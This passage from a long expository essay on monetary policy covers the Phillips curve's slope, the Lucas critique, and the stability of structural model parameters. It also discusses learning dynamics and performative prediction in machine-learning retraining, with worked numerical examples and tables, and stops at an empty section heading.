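By 2020 most economists accepted that the Phillips curve was flat, which Hazell (2024), in a conference discussion, called the consensus finding for 1978 to 2020. American inflation over the next three years was hard to reconcile with this view, and a slide in Eggertsson and Benigno's 2024 presentation reads, "We (or at least me) messed up the inflation call in 2021". With a slope of 0.34, unemployment a full point below the natural rate adds about a third of a point to inflation, but inflation rose by far more than that. Long-run expectations hardly moved, so they couldn't account for the difference either.

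Benigno and Eggertsson (2023) argue in *It's Baaack* that the curve has a bend. They measure slack by the number of job vacancies for each unemployed person. While workers are easy to find, extra demand raises inflation only a little. Once there is a labour shortage, firms bid against one another for staff, and wages and prices rise quickly. They call this shape an inverse L in a later paper, *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*. In the spring of 2022 there were about two vacancies for every unemployed American, compared with about 1.2 in 2019, although the unemployment rate was much the same.

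If they are right, control also hid the steep part of the curve. For most of the period after 1990, policy and luck kept the labour market on the flat part, which economists could estimate very accurately without knowing that the steep part existed.

The theory also implies that inflation can fall without a serious recession, as it did in the United States after 2022. But this would also have happened if cost shocks had caused the inflation and then faded. In a discussion at the Bank of Spain, Dupraz (2023) called the paper the "best case to date" for blaming an overheated labour market. Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, however, argued in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages had caused most of the American surge, while the tight labour market had contributed little at first and more later.

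Later work suggests that both explanations are partly right. Faber and Züllig (2025), in *Kinky Europe*, used regional data and found that the curve becomes at least three times as steep when the labour market is tight enough, with a sharper bend in the euro area than in the United States. But they attribute most post-pandemic inflation to other causes. Shamsfakhr (2026), in *Revisiting the Phillips Curve in the Euro Area Post-Pandemic*, measured labour shortages with newly assembled vacancy figures and found some evidence of a bend. Beschin, Paredes and colleagues (2026), in *What regional data tell us about the euro area Phillips curve*, found only a modest slope, largely shaped by expectations, in regional data from 11 countries for 1999 to 2023. This may still be consistent with a bend, because a single slope fitted to 25 years, most with plenty of slack, will be close to the slope of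 the curve's flat part.

Firms' pricing seems to have changed too. Neri, Conflitti and Lin, in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, report that euro-area firms adjusted prices much more often in 2021–22, and that this temporarily steepened the curve after a long flat period. Ascari, Carrier and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary policy in the Euro Area, when Phillips curves ... are curves*, find that when inflation is already high, cost shocks have larger effects and monetary policy is more effective against inflation. This makes it harder to tell how much inflation came from shocks and how much from demand, since the damage from an oil shock depends partly on how much inflation the central bank has already allowed.

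Economists have no single number for the slope in 2026. It is probably low when inflation is low and workers are plentiful, and several times higher otherwise. Economists disagree about whether labour shortages or more frequent price changes matter more, and they have only one recent inflation surge to judge by.

### When refitting recommends giving up control

Suppose the bank in the earlier example makes enough mistakes for the fitted slope to be zero. If it trusts the estimate, it will conclude that holding down output has no effect on inflation and stop holding it down. A cost shock of 1.4 then raises inflation by 1.4 points instead of 1. Only mistakes and missed demand shocks now move output, so the slope estimated from new data is the true 0.2. The bank goes back to controlling inflation, and the estimated slope returns to zero.

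When the data contain few mistakes, refitting leads to even stranger advice. The next table assumes that the bank starts with the true slope, re-estimates it using only the latest data, and fully trusts each new estimate.

| Slope the bank believes | Output gap it chooses after a cost shock of 1.4 | Inflation | Slope in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
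| 0.9 | −1.4 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

In the second row, the bank thinks that a boom lowers inflation, so it responds to high oil prices by creating a boom. The bank never gets back to 0.2, and the estimates never settle. This example has no stable point, whereas Sargent and Söderström's government reached one, though a bad one.

No central bank would behave like this, because its economists would reject a negative slope as absurd. An estimate near zero is more dangerous because it looks believable. The Fed's 2020 decision to worry less about a strong job market may be the closest real example. Storm's *The art of paradigm maintenance* reports the criticism that low estimates of the slope led standard models to predict only modest inflation as unemployment fell. Still, the European central banks made no such decision and were just as slow to react.

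### Finding the slope without losing control

Regional data are the least disruptive remedy because the central bank doesn't have to change its policy. But they take a great deal of work to assemble, and they can be used only to answer a narrower question than the bank's. An estimate of how a recession affects Texas relative to Illinois leaves out the effect of a national recession on expectations. Regional data also can't reveal a steep part of the curve if no region has reached it.

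A central bank could instead experiment by changing interest rates at random and recording what follows. This would work in principle, but slowly. Suppose the bank in the example adds random output gaps of half a percent in a typical year, and cost shocks have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. After 40 years of annual data, the standard error on the slope would still be about 0.16, too large to distinguish a true slope of 0.2 from zero. Larger experiments would give faster answers, but they would require the bank to cause recessions and bursts of inflation, which I doubt any legislature would tolerate for long.

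The remaining option is to use theory to rule out a negative slope, or to calculate a plausible one from how often firms change prices. But theories disagree about how large the slope is. Hazell and colleagues compare their estimate of the underlying slope, 0.0062 on a scale that allows for firms looking ahead, with the values in three well-known models. Those values range from 0.0077 to 0.085, an elevenfold difference, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how firms and workers respond to one another.

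Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that economists gave up too easily, and that Lucas and his followers exaggerated how hard it is to estimate a system while someone is controlling it. Engineers face the same problem and have developed methods for it, including rules designed to work reasonably well over a range of possible slopes. A central bank using such a rule could keep responding to inflation while its economists argued about the estimate. It would usually respond too strongly or too weakly for the true slope, and someone would still have to choose the range of slopes.

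## Structural models built to survive a change of policy

Calculating the slope of the Phillips curve from how firms set prices is a small part of the remedy that most economists took from Lucas. They model the choices of households and firms instead of just fitting equations to past behaviour. They estimate the deep parameters behind those choices, then recompute everyone's behaviour under each policy they want to compare. If those parameters really do stay the same when policy changes, a central bank can use a structural model to evaluate policies that nobody has tried.

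### A model in three equations

The standard small version is the New Keynesian model. Let x be the output gap, π inflation and i the interest rate, all measured from their normal levels, and let E mark what people expect for next year:

x = E(x) − σ(i − E(π))

π = βE(π) + κx + u

i = φπ

The first equation describes households, which put off some spending when the real interest rate rises, and σ measures how much. The second describes firms that can change their prices only occasionally, so they consider next year's inflation as well as current demand. Here β is the weight firms give the future, κ is the slope of the Phillips curve, and u is a cost shock. The third equation is the central bank's rule, which raises the interest rate by φ points for each point of inflation. The model treats a change of policy as a change in φ and assumes that σ, β and κ stay the same.

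This example sets σ and β to 1 and κ to 0.2. A cost shock adds one point to inflation this year and half a point next year, then disappears. We solve first for next year, when people expect no further shocks, so x = −i and π = 0.2x + 0.5. With φ at 1.5, inflation that year is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38. People foresee this, and their forecast enters this year's equations. The table shows what happens if the bank doubles φ to 3.

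| | Inflation this year | Output gap this year | Inflation next year | Output gap next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule (φ = 1.5) | 1.04 | −1.75 | 0.38 | −0.58 |
| New rule (φ = 3) | 0.74 | −2.85 | 0.31 | −0.94 |
| New rule, old expectations | 0.84 | −2.72 | 0.31 | −0.94 |

The last row shows the result of putting the new rule into the model while keeping this year's expectations at their old values. This leaves out about a third of the fall in this year's inflation, the part that comes from people knowing that the bank will be tougher next year too.

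Suppose that shocks like this one arrive at random every year, and that an economist who ignores expectations predicts next year's output gap from this year's inflation. The fitted coefficient would be about −0.5 under the old rule and about −1.1 under the new one, although nothing about households or firms has changed. An economist who knew σ, β and κ could have calculated the second figure before the bank changed its rule. But that figure is right only if people also understand the new rule at once and believe it, which the public apparently did not do under Volcker.

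### From productivity shocks to central bank models

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built an influential early model of this kind in 1982. Its households chose how much to work and save, its firms chose how much to invest, and random changes in productivity drove booms and recessions. Kydland and Prescott took most of the parameters from long-run averages and studies of households instead of fitting them to the business cycle. Their model had no money or sticky prices, so a central bank could not have used it to set interest rates.

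Economists later added prices and wages that adjust slowly, which allowed monetary policy to affect the real economy in the models. They call these models dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models because they follow an economy over time, subject it to random shocks, and require all its markets to be consistent with one another. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters estimated the best-known example in 2007, using seven kinds of shock and seven American data series, and found that it could compete with purely statistical models at forecasting. By then central banks were adopting the method. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) names the Federal Reserve Board, the ECB and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain as leaders, with a dozen other institutions following.

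To fit the data this well, economists had to add features with less theory behind them. V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan argued in 2009 that four of the seven shocks in the Smets–Wouters model were not really structural. One of them is a shock to wages. When wages rise by more than the rest of the model can explain, unions may have gained bargaining power, or people may have come to value their free time more. The two look the same in the data, so even a model that fits perfectly can't be used to distinguish them. But if unions have gained power, output is inefficiently low and a central bank might want to raise it, while if people value their free time more, they are working as much as they want to and the bank should leave output alone.

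They also objected to indexation, the assumption that firms that don't choose a new price automatically raise the old one in line with past inflation. Indexation helps a model match the persistence of inflation, but it conflicts with shop records, in which many prices don't change for months.

### Are the parameters deep?

The most direct way to check whether a model's parameters are stable is to estimate it with parameters that are allowed to drift. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez used 184 quarters of American data to estimate a model much like the one by Smets and Wouters. In each experiment they allowed a different parameter to change over time, and the households and firms in the model knew about the changes and planned for them.

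The Fed's response to inflation changed, as most economists expected. The coefficient measuring it was only slightly above 1 for much of the period before the mid-1970s, rose sharply under Volcker, and eased in the 1990s. But the price-setting parameters, which were supposed to be fixed, also drifted. The average time between price changes shortened in the 1960s as inflation rose, and began to lengthen again in the late 1970s. Wages became less rigid in the 1970s and more rigid once inflation came down. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez conclude that structural parameters are less structural than economists often claim.

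In these models the effect on the slope κ is large. If a fraction θ of firms keep their old price in a given quarter, a price lasts 1/(1 − θ) quarters on average, and with β close to 1

κ is proportional to (1 − θ)²/θ

The expression equals 0.083 when prices last four quarters on average (θ = 0.75) and 0.5, six times as much, when they last two (θ = 0.5). After a large change in inflation, a central bank would therefore have to refit its model's deep parameters, just as earlier economists refitted their coefficients.

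Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledge weaknesses in their estimates. Their sample is short for so many parameters. They hold the size of the shocks constant, so the drift might partly reflect shocks that became larger and then smaller. They also leave out energy prices, so the estimated changes in the pricing parameters may partly reflect an oil shock. But separate price records show that American firms changed prices less often as inflation fell, so at least some of the drift is probably real.

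A parameter can also drift because another part of the model is wrong. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez imagine an economy with two generations, in which the young save and the old spend their savings. An economist fits a model with a single household that lives forever. When birth rates change the mix of young and old, the economist's estimate of how patient people are also changes, even though nobody's patience has changed.

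One response, used in some newer models, is to let firms choose when to change their prices and treat the cost of making a change as the fixed parameter. Higher inflation then makes firms change prices more often without any parameter changing. But that cost may depend on technology, since shops with electronic price tags can change prices more cheaply than shops that print labels. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1962 that the concept of structure is "relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". A parameter can be stable enough for comparing two interest rate rules but not for comparing 2% inflation with 10%.

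Even models with optimising households and rational expectations can fail ordinary stability tests. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested three small models on American data from 1966 to 1997. Each had an equation for spending, one for inflation and one for the Fed's interest rate. The backward-looking model used only past values, the approach Lucas had warned against. The two forward-looking models used expected future values, and one of them also allowed errors to persist from quarter to quarter.

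They fitted each model twice, once with the spending and inflation coefficients held the same before and after October 1979, and once with them free to differ. The table shows the probability of an improvement in fit at least as large as the one they found if the coefficients had not changed.

| Model | Probability if nothing changed | Correlation of predicted and actual inflation, 1966–79 |
|---|---|---|
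| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Forward-looking | almost zero | −0.75 |
| Forward-looking, persistent errors | 0.0015 | 0.59 |

On this test, the backward-looking model looks stable and the other two don't. But the simple forward-looking model fit so poorly that its predictions moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation, even over the years used to fit it. Its failure on the test came entirely from shifts in average inflation and the average output gap, so the result is little evidence of whether tastes or technology changed. The 0.0015 also rises to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer allow for the small sample.

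The backward-looking model did worse in a second test, which left the date of the break open. This time it also failed (p = 0.019), and the break was most likely in the second quarter of 1983. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that no model is strictly immune to policy changes and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to choose a policy. Their evidence supports that advice better than a return to backward-looking models.

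### How large is the problem in practice?

Backward-looking equations often pass stability tests for periods when the Fed is known to have changed its behaviour. Either the effect Lucas described was small in those periods or the tests couldn't detect it.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, separated these possibilities by creating artificial economies in which Lucas was right by construction. People in them looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. The procedure was:

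1. Simulate 120 quarters under an estimate of the Fed's rule from before about 1980.
2. Simulate another 120 quarters under an estimate of its later rule, which people recognise immediately.
3. Fit backward-looking equations for output and inflation to the artificial data.
4. Run a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients differ between the two halves.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times.

He tried three estimates of the policy change and three degrees of forward-looking behaviour, which gave 18 combinations of policy change, economy and equation. If nothing had changed, the test would have detected a break about 5% of the time by chance. With a real change of policy, the median detection rate across the combinations was 6% and the highest was 15.8%.

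The coefficients also barely moved, so a weak test was not the only reason for the result. Sargent had argued that s, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, should vary greatly with the policy rule. In Rudebusch's simulations, the average estimate of s never varied by more than 0.18 across the rules. One reason is that spending in his model responded only weakly to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%.

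Rudebusch had to leave out the policies that mattered most. In two of his three estimates, the early Fed raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation (0.81 and 0.86). Policy that weak makes his model unstable, so he raised both figures to 1.1. He also ignored any change in the Fed's inflation target. His results therefore apply to adjustments within a regime that already controls inflation, and he warned against relying on a backward-looking model for policies outside historical experience.

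Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the weak early policy in their simulations. The central bank raised its rate by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation before the policy change and by 1.5 points afterwards. With such a weak early response, the model has many possible outcomes, because a rise in expected inflation lowers the real interest rate and can bring about the inflation people expected. Lubik and Surico chose one of these outcomes to simulate.

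The stronger policy reduced the standard deviation of inflation from 2.17 to 0.72 and the typical error of the fitted inflation equation from 1.55 to 0.65. The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large before and after the break, so larger errors in the first period can make it miss a change in the coefficients. The table shows how often the test found the break in the inflation equation, with and without a correction for unequal errors.

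| Change in response to inflation | Ordinary test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 9% | 45% |
| 0.4 to 1.5, with 150 quarters in each period | 19% | 78% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 10% | 23% |

The change of policy made the fitted equation's errors smaller, while the underlying shocks stayed the same size. In the last row, where policy is firm in both periods, the correction helps much less, which agrees reasonably well with Rudebusch. With samples as short as the ones economists had (82 and 61 quarters), even the corrected test missed the break more than half the time, and it detected the break in the output equation only 17% of the time.

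The two papers therefore disagree mostly about how bad policy was in the 1970s. If Orphanides is right that the Fed responded strongly but misjudged spare capacity, that would favour Rudebusch's smaller effects.

Lubik and Surico also tested American data for 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test found no break in the output or inflation equations, while the corrected test found one in the output equation in 1983 and one in the inflation equation in 1981. The dates fit a delayed response to Volcker, but smaller shocks could have arrived in the same years. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, smaller shocks reproduced the calmer economy but left inflation as persistent as before, whereas the change of policy cut their measure of persistence from 0.69 to 0.29. Other studies had found that American inflation did become less persistent, which suggests that policy was at least part of the cause.

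In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a more practical way to decide when the critique matters. They called a policy intervention modest if it would not make people think the regime had changed, and judged this by comparing the intervention with the usual surprises in the Fed's past decisions. If a central bank has often surprised markets by a quarter of a point, one more surprise of that size shouldn't change anyone's view of how the bank behaves, and a model fitted to past data can predict the effects. Leeper and Zha found that many of the options the Fed usually considered were modest but could still change the economic outlook noticeably.

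This supports much of what central banks do every few weeks, but only up to a point, because people will eventually take a series of modest surprises in the same direction for a new rule. A bank that kept rates a quarter of a point lower than usual at each meeting for two years could not assume that people's beliefs would stay the same.

### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

For larger changes of rule, economists until recently had to either trust a complete structural model or ignore expectations. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found a method that needs much less structure. Their method relies on the idea that households and firms respond in the same way to the interest rates they expect, whether those rates come from a new rule or from announced departures from the old one. An economist who has measured the effects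 of enough different departures can combine them to imitate the new rule.

Suppose that φ is 1.5 in the three-equation economy, and that an economist doesn't know the equations but has measured how interest rates and inflation respond to the cost shock and to two kinds of departure from the bank's rule. In one, the bank unexpectedly sets its rate a point above the rule this year. In the other, it announces now that it will set its rate a point above the rule next year.

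| | Interest rate this year | Inflation this year | Interest rate next year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Departure this year | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure announced for next year | −0.39 | −0.26 | 0.77 | −0.15 |
| Combination | 2.23 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

The bottom row is the first row plus 1.11 times the second and 0.47 times the third. The economist chose those two numbers so that the interest rate would be three times inflation in both years, as a rule with φ = 3 requires. Inflation comes out at 0.74 and 0.31, the same as when we solved the full model under the new rule, but the economist didn't need to know σ, β or κ.

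An older method, which Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, uses only the first kind of departure and repeats it every year. The new rule then holds in both years, but it surprises people each time. The method therefore gives first-year inflation of 0.84, making the same mistake as leaving expectations at their old values.

Imitating a rule exactly generally requires a separate kind of announced departure for every future period, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf used two. The one from a series by Christina and David Romer moves interest rates fairly briefly, and the one from Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi moves them more gradually. McKay and Wolf looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule after a shock that discourages investment. The best combination came close to a Taylor-type rule, an output gap target, a target for total spending, and a policy that balances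 inflation against output, but not to a fixed interest rate.

One of the method's two main assumptions is that the economy responds in proportion, so that a two-point departure has twice the effect of a one-point departure in good times and bad. That rules out a Phillips curve with a sharp bend, and McKay and Wolf say that the method is poorly suited to changes in the inflation target. Volcker could not have used it to predict what would happen if he ended high inflation for good.

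The method is robust to the Lucas critique in most modern models, but it also requires that policy affect people only through the interest rates they expect. This condition fails if people use the central bank's decisions to work out something the bank knows and they don't. It also fails in Lucas's own model of suppliers in scattered markets, which is behind his best-known example, because the policy rule determines how much a supplier can learn from a price.

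Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, call the theory elegant but doubt that economists can apply it. A model that includes announcements about future policy has more kinds of shock than data series, so the data can't separate all their effects. Measures from outside the model, such as the two that McKay and Wolf used, may avoid this problem if they isolate a single kind of announcement. That is hard to verify, since a Fed statement usually changes what people expect for several future dates. In 2024, Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf used structural models only to fill in the responses that can't be measured from the data. If several models fit the measured responses equally well but give different results for the rest, a central bank at least learns how much of its answer depends on theory.

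### Models and judgement at central banks

Central banks have not settled on one kind of model. The Bank of England built its forecasting around a DSGE model called COMPASS, which Bernanke criticised in his review. The ECB has a DSGE model and also a large model with a looser theoretical basis. The Fed's best-known policy model, FRB/US, which dates from 1996, is also of the looser kind. Its staff choose how expectations respond to a policy, which was Lucas's question. They can assume that people forecast from past statistical patterns, or that people know the policy fully and their forecasts match the model's own.

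Staff apply judgement mostly to the forecast itself. If a model predicts inflation of 2.4% and the staff know that a rise in energy bills will add half a point, they add half a point to the inflation equation and forecast 2.9%. Forecasters did this long before Lucas, and it makes sense for forecasts of the next few quarters, because the staff have information that the model lacks. It becomes a problem when they make the same correction quarter after quarter. Goldfeld's equation kept predicting too much money while corrections each quarter made it look tolerable, and repeated corrections can hide a DSGE model's faults in the same way.

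The Fed staff use judgement and several models to produce their main forecast. They then use FRB/US to work out how the economy would differ from that forecast if the Fed chose another path for interest rates. When the other path is modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, the assumption about expectations makes little difference. For a new framework, such as the one the Fed adopted in 2020, whether the policy looks worthwhile can depend on that assumption, because a promise to allow higher inflation later only helps now if people hear and believe it. The staff have to guess what share of the public will, because they can't infer it from σ, β and κ.

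## What the cases share, and when refitting settles

Structural models have not freed central banks from refitting, so it is worth comparing what refitting achieved in the six historical cases.

| Case and proxy | Who responded | What economists refitted | Time to recognise the failure | Main kind of failure | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1971–87: M3, then £M3 | Banks and companies, and later the government through overfunding | The M3 equation | Two to three years | Response to banking rules | An exchange rate policy, then an inflation target |
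| United States, 1974–87: M1 | Companies, banks and savers | The M1 equation, then the definition of M1 | About two years in the 1970s, under a year in 1982 | Response to deposit rules and inflation | The Fed stopped setting a range for M1 |
| Germany, 1974–98: central bank money, then M3 | Hardly anyone | The velocity trend and the choice of aggregate | No clear failure | None | The euro |
| United States, 1960–82: Phillips curve | Workers and employers | The effect of past inflation | About ten years | Response to inflation policy | Volcker's change of regime |
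| Inflation targeters since 1990: inflation forecast | Markets and private forecasters | The forecasting models | About a year, in 2021–22 | The world changed | Still in use |
| United States since 1990: slope of the Phillips curve | The central bank, by offsetting shocks | The slope | Twenty years or more | Control hid the relation | Regional data and the inflation of 2021–23 |

The "main kind of failure" listed for each case is a judgement, because most cases involved more than one kind. In three of the six, the failure came mostly from people's responses to policy, but they were responding to banking rules or to inflation more than to the proxy itself. Only the corset produced the kind of evasion described in the popular version of Goodhart's law.

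Six cases are not many, and these overlap. The oil shocks, high inflation and bank deregulation reached most of these countries within a few years of one another, and the Phillips curve appears twice. Still, refitting seems to have restored short-run fit more readily than control. Hacche's M3 equation forecast well for a year after he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, and Simpson's M1 equation made much smaller errors once it allowed for NOW accounts. But neither gave policymakers a relationship they could rely on for next year's target, because the rules for banks kept changing. A forecast for next quarter requires only that people keep behaving roughly as they did last quarter, while a target also requires the relationship to hold after the central bank acts on it.

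The repairs that lasted usually changed the target or the regime. Britain replaced its money target with an inflation target. American inflation came down after Volcker changed the Fed's policy, and economists had revised their estimates of the Phillips curve several years earlier. Germany is a partial exception, because the Bundesbank changed its velocity assumption and its aggregate and then kept its money target for another decade. Refitting may be enough when the regime is already working.

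The proxies that central banks followed loosely also lasted longest. The Bundesbank often missed its target, and an inflation targeter can drop any indicator that stops being useful. But the Fed followed its M1 ranges loosely in the 1970s, and its equation failed anyway. A central bank with low inflation and a good reputation can safely miss a target, while a government that announced one during a run on its currency can't. Some of the pattern may therefore arise because success lets central banks follow their proxies loosely.

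### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The cases can't show whether refitting would have settled if it had gone on longer under the same conditions. Economists have studied that question in theory since the 1920s. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. When the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a curve can show the outcome that each forecast would cause. If the curve has no breaks, it must somewhere touch the diagonal line on which forecast and outcome are equal, so at least one forecast would come true if published.

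This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it by trial and error. A farming example shows when they will. Farmers decide how much wheat to plant by forecasting next year's price. If they expect a high price, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price:

price = c + α × forecast

Here α is negative, and its size is the response of supply to the price divided by the response of demand. Economists call this the cobweb model. Suppose everyone starts with a forecast of 12. In the first two columns of forecasts below, farmers use the latest price as their next forecast. In the last column, they use the average of all past prices, counting that first 12 as a past price.

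| Year | α = −0.5, c = 15, latest price | α = −1.5, c = 25, latest price | α = −1.5, c = 25, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 9.92 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 9.97 |
| 5 | 10.13 | 20.13 | 9.98 |

The forecast that comes true is 10 in every column. When farmers use the latest price as their forecast, its distance from 10 is multiplied by α each year. The distance halves when α is −0.5 and grows by half when α is −1.5. The forecasts alternate above and below 10, a pattern Branch (2002) also describes for markets in which most producers forecast this way.

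Averaging works because each new price counts for less. The second forecast moves halfway towards the latest price, the third moves a third of the way, and so on, so farmers soon stop overreacting. But averaging doesn't help if α is above 1, as it might be in a market where buyers who expect higher prices rush to buy. With α at 1.5 and c at −5, the forecast that comes true is again 10, but a forecast that starts at 12 rises to 12.5, then 12.9, and keeps rising.

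Averaging also makes farmers slow to notice real changes. Suppose c jumps from 25 to 35 after 20 years, which raises the correct forecast from 10 to 14. Farmers who average all their data need about six years to close half the gap. If the jump came after 100 years, they would need more than 30. Like the economist in the earlier wage example after a change of regime, they have to choose between misleading old data and scarce new data.

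### When people learn by regression

Economists usually assume that people learn from more than a single average. Evans and McGough's *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (2020) describes least-squares learning, in which people forecast with a fitted equation and update its coefficients as new data arrive. This assumes people are roughly as clever as economists, which seems fair. But their forecasts affect the economy, so the equation they are estimating depends on what they currently believe. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* calls a model with this feature self-referential, and defines equilibrium as the point where people's beliefs about the economy match how it behaves.

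Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, worked out when learning reaches that point. Let b be the coefficients people believe in and T(b) the coefficients that are true when people believe b. The condition depends on a differential equation:

rate of change of b = T(b) − b

Least-squares learning can converge to the equilibrium if the equation leads back there after a small disturbance, but not otherwise. In the wheat example, T(b) − b is c − (1 − α)b. When α is below 1, this is positive for forecasts that are too low and negative for forecasts that are too high, so forecasts move towards 10. The results for averaging were the same, including the failure to converge when α is above 1. Evans and Honkapohja (1998), in *Stochastic gradient learning in the cobweb model*, found that the same condition is enough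 for convergence under a simpler method, in which people adjust their coefficients a little after each error.

These learners assume the economy's behaviour is fixed, although their own learning keeps changing it. Marcet and Sargent call this a "continually falsified assumption". The theorem also requires the learners' equation to include every variable that matters in the true one. The government in Sargent and Söderström's model left out expected inflation, so its refitting settled on a self-confirming equilibrium instead. In some of Marcet and Sargent's versions, the learners also ignore data that would push their estimates outside a plausible range. A central bank does something similar when it rejects a Phillips curve with the wrong slope, but this helps only if the true value is inside the range.

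Monetary policy can itself affect whether the public's learning settles. Take the three-equation model from the previous section, with the same numbers, and suppose for simplicity that people expect a normal level of output next year. Leaving out shocks, the model reduces to

inflation = α × expected inflation, with α = 1.2 / (1 + 0.2φ)

where φ is again the central bank's response to inflation. If it never responds, α is 1.2, and people who start to expect higher inflation will see even more than they expected. At φ = 1, α is exactly 1, and at φ = 1.5 it is 0.92, so expectations drift back to normal, though slowly. At φ = 3 it is 0.75.

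In a 2005 study cited by Evans and McGough, Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams found that learning could produce long periods of high inflation unless policy responded firmly enough. Other research Evans and McGough cite found that some interest rate rules consistent with the best outcome make people's learning unstable, so the economy would never reach that outcome. These findings fit reasonably well with Beyer and colleagues' estimates for the 1970s, in which the Bundesbank responded much more firmly than the British and American authorities.

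### The retraining theorem

Machine-learning researchers took up the same problem in 2020 under the name of retraining. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Each round, the developer collects the data that appeared while the last model was in use and picks the coefficients with the lowest average loss on them. The loss is a score for how bad each prediction was, such as its squared error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

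ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the model's coefficients change by one unit, the data move by at most ε units, measured by how far one would have to shift the observations to turn one set into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises sharply as the coefficients move away from their best values.
- β is a limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when an observation or a coefficient changes by one unit.

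Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the wheat example, squared error makes γ and β both equal to 2, and ε is the absolute value of α. The condition then requires α to lie between −1 and 1, which matches the two columns where farmers used the latest price.

The theorem gives no guarantee if any of its assumptions fails. For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case that violates it and in which retraining never converges. A sudden jump in how the outcome responds to the prediction can cause this. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no prediction comes true.

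Jumps like this are common because people often act when a number crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the example of public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students just above it. The corset was similar, because a bank paid no penalty until its deposits passed a limit.

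Farina and Perdomo show that averaging helps here too. If the developer refits to all past data, the predictions in the jumping example approach one half, which is also the prediction with the lowest loss. More generally, they prove that a developer who keeps all past models and picks one at random for each prediction can reach a stable mixture, however people respond. In a stable mixture, no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. This result is more useful to a website with millions of users than to a central bank, which would have to choose its inflation model at random each month.

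Convergence also takes time. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice" and calculate how many models a developer must deploy to reach stability without that assumption. Their method needs roughly d × log(1/error) models, where d is the number of coefficients and error is the remaining distance from stability. For five coefficients and an error of 0.01, this is about 23 models, ignoring constants that could make the true number much larger. A large social media platform might release that many in a year, but a central bank that tried one policy a year would need more than two decades. The correct interest rate coefficient for American M1 changed twice in about five years.

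In practice, developers stop retraining when the updates become small. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that retraining reaches the stable point exactly only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Small updates can be misleading, though. In the late 1970s, the error of the American M1 equation held steady for more than a year and then grew again.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proposes penalising large predictions as another way to make retraining settle. With a penalty of strength δ, the wheat forecast becomes (c + α × last forecast)/(1 + δ), which converges if the absolute value of α is below 1 + δ. With α at −1.5, c at 25 and δ at 1, the forecast settles at 7.14, but the price is then 14.29, twice the forecast.

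Hardt's remedy is to work out the response from successive forecasts. When farmers used the latest price, their forecasts went from 12 to 7 to 14.5. The second change was −1.5 times the first, so α is −1.5, c is 25 and the correct forecast is 10, even though the forecasts were diverging. The calculation depends on the response staying the same. If c had risen to 27 between the two prices, the third forecast would have been 16.5 and the estimate of α would have been −1.9. Real prices also contain chance errors, so two changes would rarely be enough to estimate α.

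### Stable points and optimal points

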